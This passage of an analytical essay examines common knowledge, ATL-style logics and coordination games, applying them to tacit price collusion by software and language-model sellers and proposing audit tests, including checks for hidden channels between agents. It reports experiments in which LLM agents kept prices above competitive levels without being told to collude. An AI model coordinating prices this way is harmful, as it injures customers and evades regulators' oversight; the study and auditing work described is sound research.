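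Small uncertainties about timing cause a similar problem even when every message arrives. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) describes a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, sent at a time the receiver does not know. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes more time to establish, so the content may never become common knowledge. By the standard definition, delays on a video call prevent anything said on it from becoming common knowledge.

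They also describe two generals who coordinate successfully in such conditions. Both want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is sure to arrive within one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They do not gain common knowledge in the usual sense before sundown, but they can succeed if one starts preparing when he sends the emissary and the other starts when the emissary arrives.

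Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition that fits this case by tying each person's knowledge to an event instead of a shared moment. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew, and so on. Agents in the version of ATL used here always know how many steps have passed, which gives them something close to a shared clock. Software agents on a real network have no perfect clock, so if the model includes their delays, the test could fail groups that coordinate without difficulty.

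### The electronic mail game

The generals' problem gets harder if each general looks after his own interests. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that two players may fail to coordinate even when a long chain of "I know that you know" statements is true. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the result with generals. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared, he sends a message, and the two generals then exchange confirmations until a message gets lost. A general gets 1 for joining a successful attack, −M for joining a failed one, and 0 for staying put.

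Suppose M is 9, the enemy is prepared with probability 10 percent, and each message goes missing with probability 1 percent. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The second general receives nothing. The probability that the enemy is prepared is now about 92 percent, so he stays put.
2. The first general knows that the enemy is unprepared but gets no confirmation. Either his message or the reply went missing, and the loss of his own message is slightly more likely, at 50.3 percent. In that case his colleague stays put. Attacking would cost him 9 about half the time and gain him 1 at best otherwise, so he stays put too.
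3. The second general gets the first message but no answer to his confirmation. He faces the same odds and also stays put, and so on for any number of messages.

Neither general ever attacks. But if both could be relied on to obey orders, the first could be told to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second to attack if he has received at least one message. Both would then attack 99 percent of the times the enemy was unprepared.

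Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, rejects the conclusion that self-interested agents must stay put. He argues that it depends on a hidden assumption that the agents have common belief in each other's rationality. He constructs models in which both generals are rational and attack after finitely many messages, even though they believe each other rational only up to some finite level. A general who has received several messages may think that any sensible colleague would attack by now. Lederman also cites experiments in which many people choose the equivalent of attacking. Without common belief in rationality, then, the electronic mail game gives little support to the claim that coordination requires common knowledge.

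### Common p-belief

Game theory has a weaker condition, common p-belief, that fits this problem better than long chains of knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989) developed it in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is practically common knowledge.

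The payoffs determine how high p has to be. A general who thinks his colleague will attack with probability p expects p − (1 − p)M from attacking an unprepared enemy. This is at least zero when p is at least M/(M + 1), which is 0.9 when M is 9. Morris and Shin show that if it is common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared, the generals have an equilibrium in which both attack, so neither would gain by staying put if the other follows the plan.

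One message with no confirmation is enough to produce common p-belief. If 1 percent of messages are lost and this one arrives, it is common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Endless confirmations make coordination harder. Whoever sent the last message always thinks it was probably lost, so common p-belief never arises for any p of one half or more.

The robots do not need even this much. If the deals are equally likely, they have common p-belief that their plan wins only for p up to ½. A robot a that holds the Queen gives the plan a 50 percent chance, and the chain around the ring reaches that robot for any higher p, so common p-belief fails. The team still wins five deals in six. Morris and Shin attribute the difference to the agents' interests. Agents who will follow a rule, or who want exactly the same thing, can succeed with high probability without any strong form of shared belief,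 but agents who would each like to avoid the risk need common p-belief. Sellers with separate profits are in this second group unless something else holds them to the plan.

Common p-belief has limits too. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere along a street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end when it is dry and the restaurant at the other end when it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. Each wants to be close to the other, so each shifts slightly towards where the other might go if the forecast is wrong. These shifts add up until the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot in all weathers, however accurate the forecast. The claim that coordination requires common knowledge is thus more plausible for agents who choose from a continuous range, as sellers nearly do when they set prices, and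 who want their choices to depend on circumstances. But such agents can still coordinate on one fixed choice, which may be all a cartel wants.

Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, discusses another of Lederman's arguments and points out that small errors in perception can also undermine common p-belief. Two people look at a ship's mast that seems three metres tall to one of them. For all she knows, it seems slightly shorter to the other, who may in turn think it seems slightly shorter still to her. Enough of these steps lead to a mast of almost any height. The chain works like the ring of deals. If every agent in a model reads prices with a slight error, the neighbourhood could likewise grow to contain almost every price.

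### Adding probabilities to ATL

Probabilistic versions of ATL let an analyst require a minimum probability of success instead of a guarantee. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥d φ means that coalition A has a joint strategy that makes φ true with probability at least d, whatever the others do. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) defines such a logic for memoryless agents with partial information and names card games as a natural use for it.

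In their models, chance can deal the cards. If the deals are equally likely, before the deal ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩^≥d (eventually win) is true for every d up to 5/6 and false above that. This threshold measures how well the robots can do, and a regulator can decide what level to worry about.

It matters whether the model starts before or after the deal, because the logic gives probabilities to future events but not to the situations an agent currently can't tell apart. As in the objective reading, a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state. Once the robots hold their cards, some strategy is certain to win with the actual deal, so the formula is true even for d = 1. Starting the model before the deal avoids this by making the cards a future event.

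An analyst could also combine a threshold with the common-knowledge reading and require a probability of at least d from every deal in the neighbourhood. The robots' plan then scores zero because it always loses from (Queen, Ace). If a tosses a fair coin to decide whether to keep the Queen, the team wins at least half the time from every deal. No strategy can guarantee more, since keeping the Queen more often raises the chance of winning from (Queen, Ace) but lowers it equally from (Queen, King). The coin does not change the result of the original test. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) notes that randomising is useless to a team that has to be sure of reaching its goal.

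The robots' score is 5/6 if chance deals the cards and 1/2 if an opponent who knows their plan chooses the deal. Ordinary ATL treats the dealer as an opponent. For sellers whose costs depend on the weather or the oil price, chance is usually the better model.

### Histories that the plan rules out

The test can also be too strict because, as with Hanabi, the neighbourhood includes histories that the coalition's own plan rules out. Suppose robot a puts a coin in a red or a blue box while robot b looks away, and b then has to name the right box. They plan for a to use the red box and b to name red. At the start, there is only one history to consider and the plan is sure to win, so the robots pass the test.

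Robot a now puts the coin in the red box, as planned. Robot b did not see this, so its answer also has to be right for a coin in the blue box, and no single answer is right for both. The robots therefore fail the test halfway through the plan, even though the plan is guaranteed to succeed.

The same could happen to sellers who can't see each other's discounts. Even if their joint strategy forbids discounts and everyone follows it, it must also succeed after histories in which a rival gave one.

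Halpern and Moses, by contrast, take the generals' rules as given and consider only the courses of events those rules can produce. On that approach, the coin can only be in the red box, and b knows it. Their theorem therefore does not justify the wider neighbourhood used in the test, even for groups that never fail.

An analyst can avoid some of the problem by applying the test at the start, before any member has made a hidden move. The analyst could instead give each candidate strategy its own neighbourhood, containing only the histories it could have produced. This would let the robots with the boxes pass the test at every stage. It would not change the result for the card game, because the deal comes before either robot moves.

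The narrower neighbourhood is reasonable only if the members know which plan the others are following and trust them to carry it out without mistakes. If robot a sometimes drops the coin in the wrong box, b should allow for the coin being in the blue box. If the robots never settled on red, b has no reason to rule out the blue box, however well it understands the game.

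## Two generals choosing an hour: common knowledge without a shared choice

Hawke (2017), in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, describes two generals who know far more than the pair with the messenger. Their armies are in the hills above an enemy fortress, and they are sure to win if both attack at the same time. It is common knowledge between them that both armies are there, that both generals want to win and that neither can win alone. But they can't send messages and never agreed on a time. Hawke concludes that they can't guarantee victory, though they might win by luck.

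Suppose that they can attack at five or at six:

| | b attacks at five | b attacks at six |
|---|---|---|
| a attacks at five | win | lose |
| a attacks at six | lose | win |

The generals know everything about their situation, so they pass the common-knowledge test if they have at least one winning plan. They have two, attacking together at five or attacking together at six, but neither general can tell which hour the other will pick. If each tosses a coin to choose the hour, they win half the time. They pass the test without a reliable way to succeed, so the sufficiency claim is false.

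Adding more hours makes coordination harder. Two generals who pick at random from twelve hours win one time in twelve, and four players who pick at random from ten options would match once in a thousand tries. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) treats games of this form, in which all players must pick the same option, as the hardest to coordinate. Random players have a lower chance of winning these games than any others with the same numbers of players and options, as long as every option could be part of a win.

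Logicians had noticed this selection problem before Hawke. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance point out in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007) that a team may have several plans that each work but are incompatible with one another, so its members may be unable to choose parts that fit together. Liu, Xiong and colleagues write in *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (2020) that most logics in the ATL family ignore coordination within a coalition. Hawke argues that the usual definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ suits only coalitions whose members can talk and agree on a plan.

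Hawke also describes generals who can talk but win only if they attack during the changing of the guard, and neither knows when that is. The common-knowledge test gives the right result for them, because they lack knowledge of the situation, and no single hour wins in every state of the neighbourhood.

A theorem in Jamroga (2006), *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play*, does not rescue the sufficiency claim, because it treats the coalition as a single chooser. Under the theorem, a coalition that has common knowledge of how to win also has common knowledge that it will win by playing rationally, which means never adopting a joint strategy when another one is better. A rational coalition therefore avoids "general a at five, general b at six", which is worse than "both at five". But general a controls only one army, and for that army neither hour is better than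 the other.

### An operator for coalitions that cannot talk

Hawke starts from Coalition Logic, the part of ATL that looks only one step ahead, and adds a second operator. The formula ((a, b))φ means that a and b can guarantee φ at the next step even if they can't communicate. Hawke makes four assumptions:

- **Solidarity:** it is common knowledge who belongs to the coalition and that each member treats its goal as their own.
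- **Minimal rationality:** it is common knowledge that a member with an action that guarantees the goal will take one, and that no member willingly takes an action that rules the goal out.
- **Complete information:** the structure of the game is common knowledge.
- **Perfect information:** the current state is always common knowledge.

Solidarity is a poor fit for sellers, since each may gain by undercutting the others. Hawke makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where players need binding commitments as well as communication to cooperate.

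Call an action hopeless if it makes the goal fail whatever the partner does. With two agents, ((a, b))φ is true when both of these conditions hold:

1. Some pair of actions achieves φ.
2. One of the agents has an action that achieves φ against every action of the partner that is not hopeless.

Each agent can infer that its partner will avoid hopeless actions. If that leaves either agent with an action that is sure to work, that agent takes it and the pair succeeds. The table applies this reasoning to four of Hawke's games, with hours in place of numbered actions. In the last game the generals can also attack at seven, which always fails.

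| Pairs of hours that win | Hopeless hours | Sure to work against the rest | ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ X win | ((a, b)) win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five–five and six–six | none | none | true | false |
| all except six–six | none | five | true | true |
| only five–five | six | five | true | true |
| five–five and six–six, with seven available | seven | none | true | false |

Ordinary Coalition Logic cannot give the same results, however the goal is worded. Hawke proves that its formulas cannot distinguish the game where only five–five wins from the game where seven–seven also wins. In both games, the generals can win together, neither can win alone, and either alone can make the attack fail. Coalition Logic describes only these abilities, not how many winning plans the generals have to choose from.

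### Narrow goals, divided tasks and third parties

Under ATL, a coalition that can guarantee a result can also guarantee anything that result implies. This rule does not hold for Hawke's operator. The generals can guarantee "we win at five", because choosing six cannot achieve that goal and both know it. They cannot guarantee "we win", even though winning at five implies winning.

Two sellers who fail the test when the goal is "both sellers charge the same high price" would pass it if the analyst chose "both sellers charge exactly 1.80" instead. Under the solidarity assumption, the narrower goal gives the sellers the information they lack. The formula should therefore name a goal that the agents have, not one that the analyst picked after seeing the prices.

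Two agents who can each secure a result also cannot always secure both results together, as they can under ATL. Hawke's counterexample fits the generals. To win, general a must not attack later than b, and b must not attack later than a. Each general can make sure he is not later than the other by attacking at five. But a could instead attack at six to make sure that b is not later, and b could do the same for a. They would have to settle which general secures which condition, which again means choosing between five and six.

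Hawke defines the operator for two agents only, because the obvious extension fails when a third agent is present. Suppose that a and b form a coalition and c is an outsider. If a and b both take action 1, they succeed whatever c does. If either takes action 0, c can stop them but might not. Both should clearly take action 1, but the extended definition makes the formula false, because action 0 could still succeed and no action by a or b alone guarantees success. Hawke tentatively suggests that members should also discard any action that isn't part of a joint plan that works whatever outsiders do.

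That change deals with the outsider, but not with every coalition of three. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) describe three robbers who want to steal a cake. Casper has a crowbar for the front door, Jonathan has a lantern for the dark basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need to reach the cake. A constable scatters them before they agree on a way in. They get the cake if Jesper and Casper both go to the front door, or if Jesper and Jonathan both go to the basement.

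None of the robbers has a hopeless option or one that is sure to work, so they count as unable to succeed even under Hawke's revised rule. But Casper's crowbar is useless in the basement and Jonathan's lantern is useless at the front door, so Casper should go to the front and Jonathan to the basement. The plan then works wherever Jesper goes.

### Better reasoning, conventions and focal points

Casper rejects the basement because the front door is a better option for him, even though the basement might have worked. Game theorists say that one action dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Agents who discard dominated actions, and expect the others to do so, can repeat the process on the actions that remain. Hawke gives this example:

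| | b takes 0 | b takes 1 | b takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a takes 0 | lose | win | win |
| a takes 1 | win | win | lose |
| a takes 2 | win | lose | lose |

No action here always wins or always fails, so ((a, b)) win is false. But for b, action 1 wins whenever action 2 does, and also when a takes action 1. If b discards action 2, a's action 1 wins whichever remaining action b takes.

Liu, Liang and Liu (2023), in *Epistemic JAADL*, build a logic on this idea for any number of agents, including agents with false beliefs. A coalition is able to reach a goal if every joint strategy that survives repeated elimination achieves it. They also prove that a coalition is not able to reach a goal if no member has a strategy that is sure to win and no member believes that any of their own strategies is better than another, because elimination then never starts. The generals are in this position. Attacking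 at five wins only if the other general also attacks at five, and the same is true of six, so neither hour dominates the other.

Better reasoning about the structure of the game won't help them either. Goranko and colleagues ask what players could achieve if they followed only rules that ignore the names of the options, as players from different galaxies might have to. Swapping the names "five" and "six" leaves the generals' game unchanged, so such a rule must treat the two hours alike. Since it has to allow at least one hour, it allows both.

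In other games, players can use symmetry to settle on a choice. Suppose general a can attack at dawn, noon or dusk. General b can join the dawn attack by one road, and the noon or dusk attack by either of two roads. Both generals have a reason to pick dawn because it is the only hour of its kind, even though b has more options that match noon. Noon and dusk are interchangeable, so generals who aim for one of them may miss each other. Goranko and colleagues regard choosing dawn as rational, but they admit that it is hard to separate reasoning from convention. A rule such as "prefer options with a prime number of winning matches" also ignores the options' names, yet it seems arbitrary.

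Once players can use names, a convention lets them win every game that can be won. They agree beforehand on a ranking of the options and always take the first winning combination. The generals, for example, could agree to attack at the earliest hour that works. For sellers, though, such an agreement would be a step towards explicit collusion, even if they never communicated again.

Players may also settle on an option without agreement because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling made such options, known as focal points, famous in 1960. Goranko and colleagues give the example of friends who lose each other in a city and all go to the main railway station. Generals might choose dawn, and sellers might choose a round price such as 2.00. Language models trained on similar text could share many such associations. Past success can also create a focal point, because players who matched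 once by luck can repeat what they did. Hawke excludes focal points by assuming that the agents cannot avoid the problem by describing it differently.

All these solutions depend on facts that a game structure leaves out, such as how the agents reason, what they have agreed or which options catch their attention. For example, two pairs of generals might each have to choose between attacking at five and at six, but only one pair shares a custom of attacking as early as possible. A test that uses only the game structure must give the same result for both pairs, so it will be wrong about one of them.

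### Knowing that a plan works and knowing who follows it

Hawke's generals have common knowledge that "both at five" wins, but not that they are both following it. The binary consensus problem, as Sierra Miranda and Studer set it up, separates these two kinds of common knowledge. One agent starts with the value 0 and the other with 1. They exchange values over a reliable channel, so both values are common knowledge, and they must agree on one of them. Agent a picks the smaller value but does not announce the choice, and agent b cannot see it.

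Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a's choice of 0 becomes common knowledge exactly when a's strategy of picking the smaller value is common knowledge. If b does not know the strategy, b cannot rule out that a picked 1. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b knows it, then a does not know that b knows the value. The proof repeats this argument at each higher level of knowledge.

This version of the problem defines agreement as common knowledge of the value, so the theorem does not imply that two agents need common knowledge just to choose the same thing. If general a always attacks at five and general b knows this, b will also attack at five and they will win, even if a does not know that b knows.

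### The repaired test

To restore the sufficiency claim, the test has to cover how the agents choose as well as what they could achieve. Let W be the set of joint strategies that achieve φ from every history in the common-knowledge neighbourhood. The original test requires only that W is not empty. Now suppose that the members, numbered 1 to n, have a selection rule r, which allows each member i a non-empty set of strategies r(i). The rule must allow the same strategies throughout the neighbourhood, so that every member can work out what it permits. A coalition passes the repaired test if some rule r meets two conditions:

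1. Every combination of strategies that the rule allows is in W, that is, r(1) × … × r(n) ⊆ W.
2. It is common knowledge among the members that each of them follows r.

The first condition adapts Goranko and colleagues' definition of what it means for a principle to solve a game. The rule "attack at the earliest hour that could work" satisfies it, but "attack at any hour that could work" does not, because it allows one general to choose five and the other six. Generals with the earliest-hour rule pass the repaired test if the rule is common knowledge between them.

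Some forms of collusion involve no difficult selection. If the goal is to keep every price at or above 1.80, the rule "charge at least 1.80" satisfies the first condition, because any combination of such prices achieves the goal. Selection is harder when sellers must match or take turns, for example when deciding which of them wins which auction.

The first condition alone adds nothing to the original test, because whenever W contains a joint strategy, the rule "follow that strategy" satisfies it. Only the second condition makes the test stricter. It concerns the agents, not the market, so an analyst cannot run the repaired test on a model of the market alone. The second condition also requires the members to follow the rule, so if a seller would gain by breaking it, the analyst needs some reason to think that the seller won't.

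If both conditions hold, the coalition achieves φ, so the repaired test is sufficient. It is not necessary, because general b may know a's habits and choose the same hour. Two programs that both happen to choose the earliest hour will also succeed, without knowing anything about each other.

Documents could provide evidence of a selection rule. A software vendor might state in its public manual that its pricing agent always breaks ties in favour of the higher round number. If all the sellers use that vendor and know that the others do, the manual is good evidence of a shared rule. A private instruction to one seller's agent is much weaker evidence, because the rivals may not know about it.

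An auditor could also run an experiment in which agents in separate sessions try to match one another on ten interchangeable options. Agents that choose at random should match about one time in ten, so a much higher rate suggests a shared rule. The auditor could then shuffle the labels and the order of the options separately for each agent. If the agents were relying on a convention or a focal point, the match rate should fall back to one in ten. If it doesn't, the auditor should look for a hidden channel, because no rule could produce those matches without one.

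A high match rate alone would not show that the agents know about the rule. The auditor could test for this knowledge by varying what it tells each agent about its partner. An agent that picks 2.00 when it believes its partner runs on the same software, but picks at random otherwise, is probably relying on what it expects the partner to do. The auditor could also ask each agent what its partner will choose, and what the partner expects it to choose. Correct answers would be evidence of a few levels of knowledge, but no finite set of questions can establish all the levels that common knowledge requires.

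## Sellers who see each other's prices

Price setting is the standard example of tacit collusion, but the common-knowledge test works poorly for it. Suppose two sellers each post a price of 1.47, 1.66 or 1.92 every round, and both see both prices before the next round. Each state of the game structure records the pair of prices just posted, except for a starting state, which represents the game before any prices are posted. The test checks whether the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G high is true in the starting state, where "high" means that nobody has just posted a price below 1.92.

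The state shows both prices, so each seller can tell any two histories apart, and the common-knowledge neighbourhood of a history contains only that history. The sellers therefore pass the test if any joint strategy works, and "always post 1.92" does. This strategy also works after a seller has cut a price, because it returns prices to 1.92 in the next round and keeps them there.

A marketplace can't make this formula false by hiding prices or any other information. A seller who always posts 1.92 needs no information, so the strategy is uniform and succeeds however large the neighbourhood grows. The same is true for any number of sellers and any price they are free to set. The sellers could also keep prices at 1.47 for ever, so their ability to keep them high is no evidence that they will.

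The test therefore gives the same answer for every market whose sellers set their own prices, including all of Lee's. The first condition of the repaired test doesn't help, because sellers who follow the rule "post 1.92" can't make mismatched choices. That leaves the second condition, common knowledge that every seller follows the rule. A seller has good reason to doubt that its rivals will follow the rule if they would earn more by breaking it.

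### What undercutting pays

The three prices come from a simulated market that economists have used in many experiments, including those that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran with AI sellers. Each unit costs 1.00 to supply, and customers can buy from either seller or not at all. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

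units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The table gives seller 1's profit per round.

| Seller 1 posts | Seller 2 posts 1.47 | Seller 2 posts 1.66 | Seller 2 posts 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| 1.66 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
| 1.92 | 11.8 | 20.0 | 33.8 |

Two sellers acting as a single monopolist would both charge 1.92. But if one seller charges 1.92, the other does best by charging 1.66, and if one charges 1.66, the other does best by charging 1.47, the competitive price.

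So neither seller has a reason to charge 1.92 in a single round, but repeating the game can give them one. Suppose each seller posts 1.92 as long as both have always done so, and posts 1.47 forever after any other price. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A unit of profit is worth δ units now if it comes in the next round, δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on.

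A seller that keeps to 1.92 earns 33.75 in every round, which is worth 33.75/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 41.2 once and 22.3 in every later round. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

33.75/(1 − δ) ≥ 41.2 + δ × 22.3/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39.

The threat is credible because once both sellers post 1.47, neither gains by posting a different price. Most firms are easily patient enough. For example, a firm that changes its prices daily and discounts profits at 10 percent a year has a daily δ of about 0.9997.

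The same calculation works for other markets, with the general threshold

(deviation profit − collusive profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit).

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove this for a simplified model in which sellers choose only between a collusive and a competitive price. They also prove that the threshold rises with the collusive price. In the market above, sellers need a δ of only 0.17 to sustain a price of 1.70, and 0.26 to sustain 1.80. A harsher punishment, such as a period of selling near cost, might deter less patient sellers too.

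Information matters for incentives, even though it made no difference to the ATL formula. Suppose a seller's rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ. Keppo and colleagues show that the seller then needs a discount factor of at least

(deviation − collusive)/(deviation − collusive + ρ × (collusive − competitive)).

With the profits above, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.56 if it notices half the time. If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience makes the high price worth keeping.

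### Adding incentives to the formula

ATL cannot express that no seller gains by deviating from a joint plan. To check whether seller 1 would gain, we need to change its strategy while keeping seller 2's fixed. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ expresses what seller 1 can guarantee whatever seller 2 does, not what it can achieve when seller 2 follows the plan.

Strategy Logic, a more expressive relative of ATL, solves this by giving strategies names. Let V₁(s₁, s₂) be seller 1's total discounted profit when the sellers follow strategies s₁ and s₂, and define V₂ in the same way. The missing claim is then

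There is a strategy s₁ for seller 1 and a strategy s₂ for seller 2 that together keep prices high, and neither seller can raise its own payoff, V₁ or V₂, by switching strategies while the other does not: ∃s₁ ∃s₂ [ s₁ and s₂ keep prices high, and V₁(t₁, s₂) ≤ V₁(s₁, s₂) for every t₁, and V₂(s₁, t₂) ≤ V₂(s₁, s₂) for every t₂ ].

The strategy "always post 1.92" now fails, because a seller could post 1.66 against it and earn 41.2 in every round. The strategies that threaten a permanent return to 1.47 succeed if δ is at least 0.39. Basic Strategy Logic handles only goals that are true or false, so comparing discounted profits requires an extension with numerical values. To rule out empty threats, the analyst should also require that no seller would gain by deviating after any history, including those in which a seller has already undercut.

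Rational verification, a branch of computer science, asks whether a formula holds in some equilibrium of this kind or in all of them:

| Question | Two sellers who ignore the future (δ = 0) | Two patient sellers (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Can they keep prices at 1.92? | yes | yes |
| Do they keep them there in some equilibrium? | no | yes |
| Do they keep them there in every equilibrium? | no | no |

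The second question improves on the original test because it separates patient sellers from sellers who ignore the future. For patient sellers, the answer to the third question is no. "Always post 1.47" is also an equilibrium, as are many plans with prices in between, so the selection problem returns. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the theory of repeated games, which identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain but does not predict which one they will reach. Researchers have to run the agents to find out.

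### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The best-known early experiment used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm learns by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation. In the 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, which used the two-seller market above, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the algorithm updates the score of the price it chose. Keppo and colleagues, who later used the same method, set the rule as

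new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the new situation).

The algorithm usually picks the highest-scoring price but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. The finished table defines a memoryless strategy, with one price for each state.

Lee recounts that Calvano's algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude. They also learned to punish a rival for cutting its price and then to return to the high price, much as the theory of repeated games suggests.

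Later work made this result look less general. According to Lee's survey, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices can depend on whether an algorithm also learns what the prices it didn't choose would have earned. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. The clearest exception was a pair of sellers running UCB, an algorithm that raises its profit estimates for prices it has rarely tried. Their prices stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't observe the rival's price, so these high prices are hard to explain as the result of a threat to punish undercutting.

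Such algorithms were also unlikely to be a danger in practice because they learned slowly. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million rounds to reach competitive prices. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years.

Language models removed this obstacle because they need no training in the market. Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 control of the two sellers for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first stressed long-run profit, and the second also mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets,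 but they were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced the prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes when they replaced its plan.

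Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and that the effect faded over several rounds. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the punishments were mild. Under the first set of instructions, an agent cut its price by an average of about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival had cut in the previous round. If a rival dropped its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round, an agent responding at this average rate would cut its own by less than three cents. By the demand formula above, the rival would gain more than 7 in the first round and lose less than 3 in total over all later rounds, so undercutting would be profitable however patient the rival was. Agents may respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest, but the estimates do not show that the agents had found an equilibrium.

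Lee's four-seller markets provide similar evidence. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 percent. Yet prices stayed high in both all-Gemini and all-Claude markets. The incentive formula is true if some stable plan for high prices exists, whether or not the agents follow that plan.

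This behaviour persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned 27.2 a round, a little under halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues looked for conditions under which such collusion breaks down. Their sellers operated in the same market and ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model based on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each agent its cost, records of up to 100 past rounds and its own latest plan, but not the demand formula. They instructed it to maximise discounted profit with a discount factor δ of 0.95. They ran each condition ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds otherwise.

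Two patient agents settled at a price 22 percent above the competitive level, after 195 rounds on average. Groups of three reached 36 percent above it in about the same time. Groups of four took 542 rounds and reached only 11 percent, and groups of five never settled, ending at 3 percent.

The baseline for all these percentages is 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower and the monopoly price is higher. The table adds both prices, calculated from the demand formula, and the discount factor sellers would need to sustain the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to competition.

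| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | δ needed | Price reached | Above 1.47 | Above own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Collusion weakened but did not disappear as the number of sellers grew beyond three. Measured against the right baseline, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, and five still charged 15 percent above it. The figure for five may be too low because it uses the lowest price that any seller charged in round 1,000.

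The formula ⟨⟨all sellers⟩⟩ G high is true in every row. The stronger claim that some equilibrium keeps prices at the monopoly level is also true in every row, because the agents' δ of 0.95 is well above every threshold. So ability and incentive, as the formulas express them, don't explain the difference between three sellers and five.

The agents' expectations may explain this. With three sellers, one agent justified its price of 2.00 by saying it matched competitors' prices and avoided needless changes. With five, agents wrote about being undercut and a race to the bottom. If those notes reflect why the agents chose their prices, which is uncertain with language models, the five sellers lacked the confidence in one another that the second condition of the repaired test requires.

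The three sellers' success may also be partly luck. The monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, a natural focal point, so agents drawn to round numbers would choose it without working out what a monopolist would charge. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00. The agents in those markets had coordinated on a price that hurt customers and left each seller with less than half the competitive profit.

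### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues also paired agents that differed in one respect. Prices never settled in the last two rows of the table, where the figure is the average of the lowest price in round 1,000.

| Pair of sellers | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents that ignore the future | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient agent, one that ignores the future | 1.62 | 10% |
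| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

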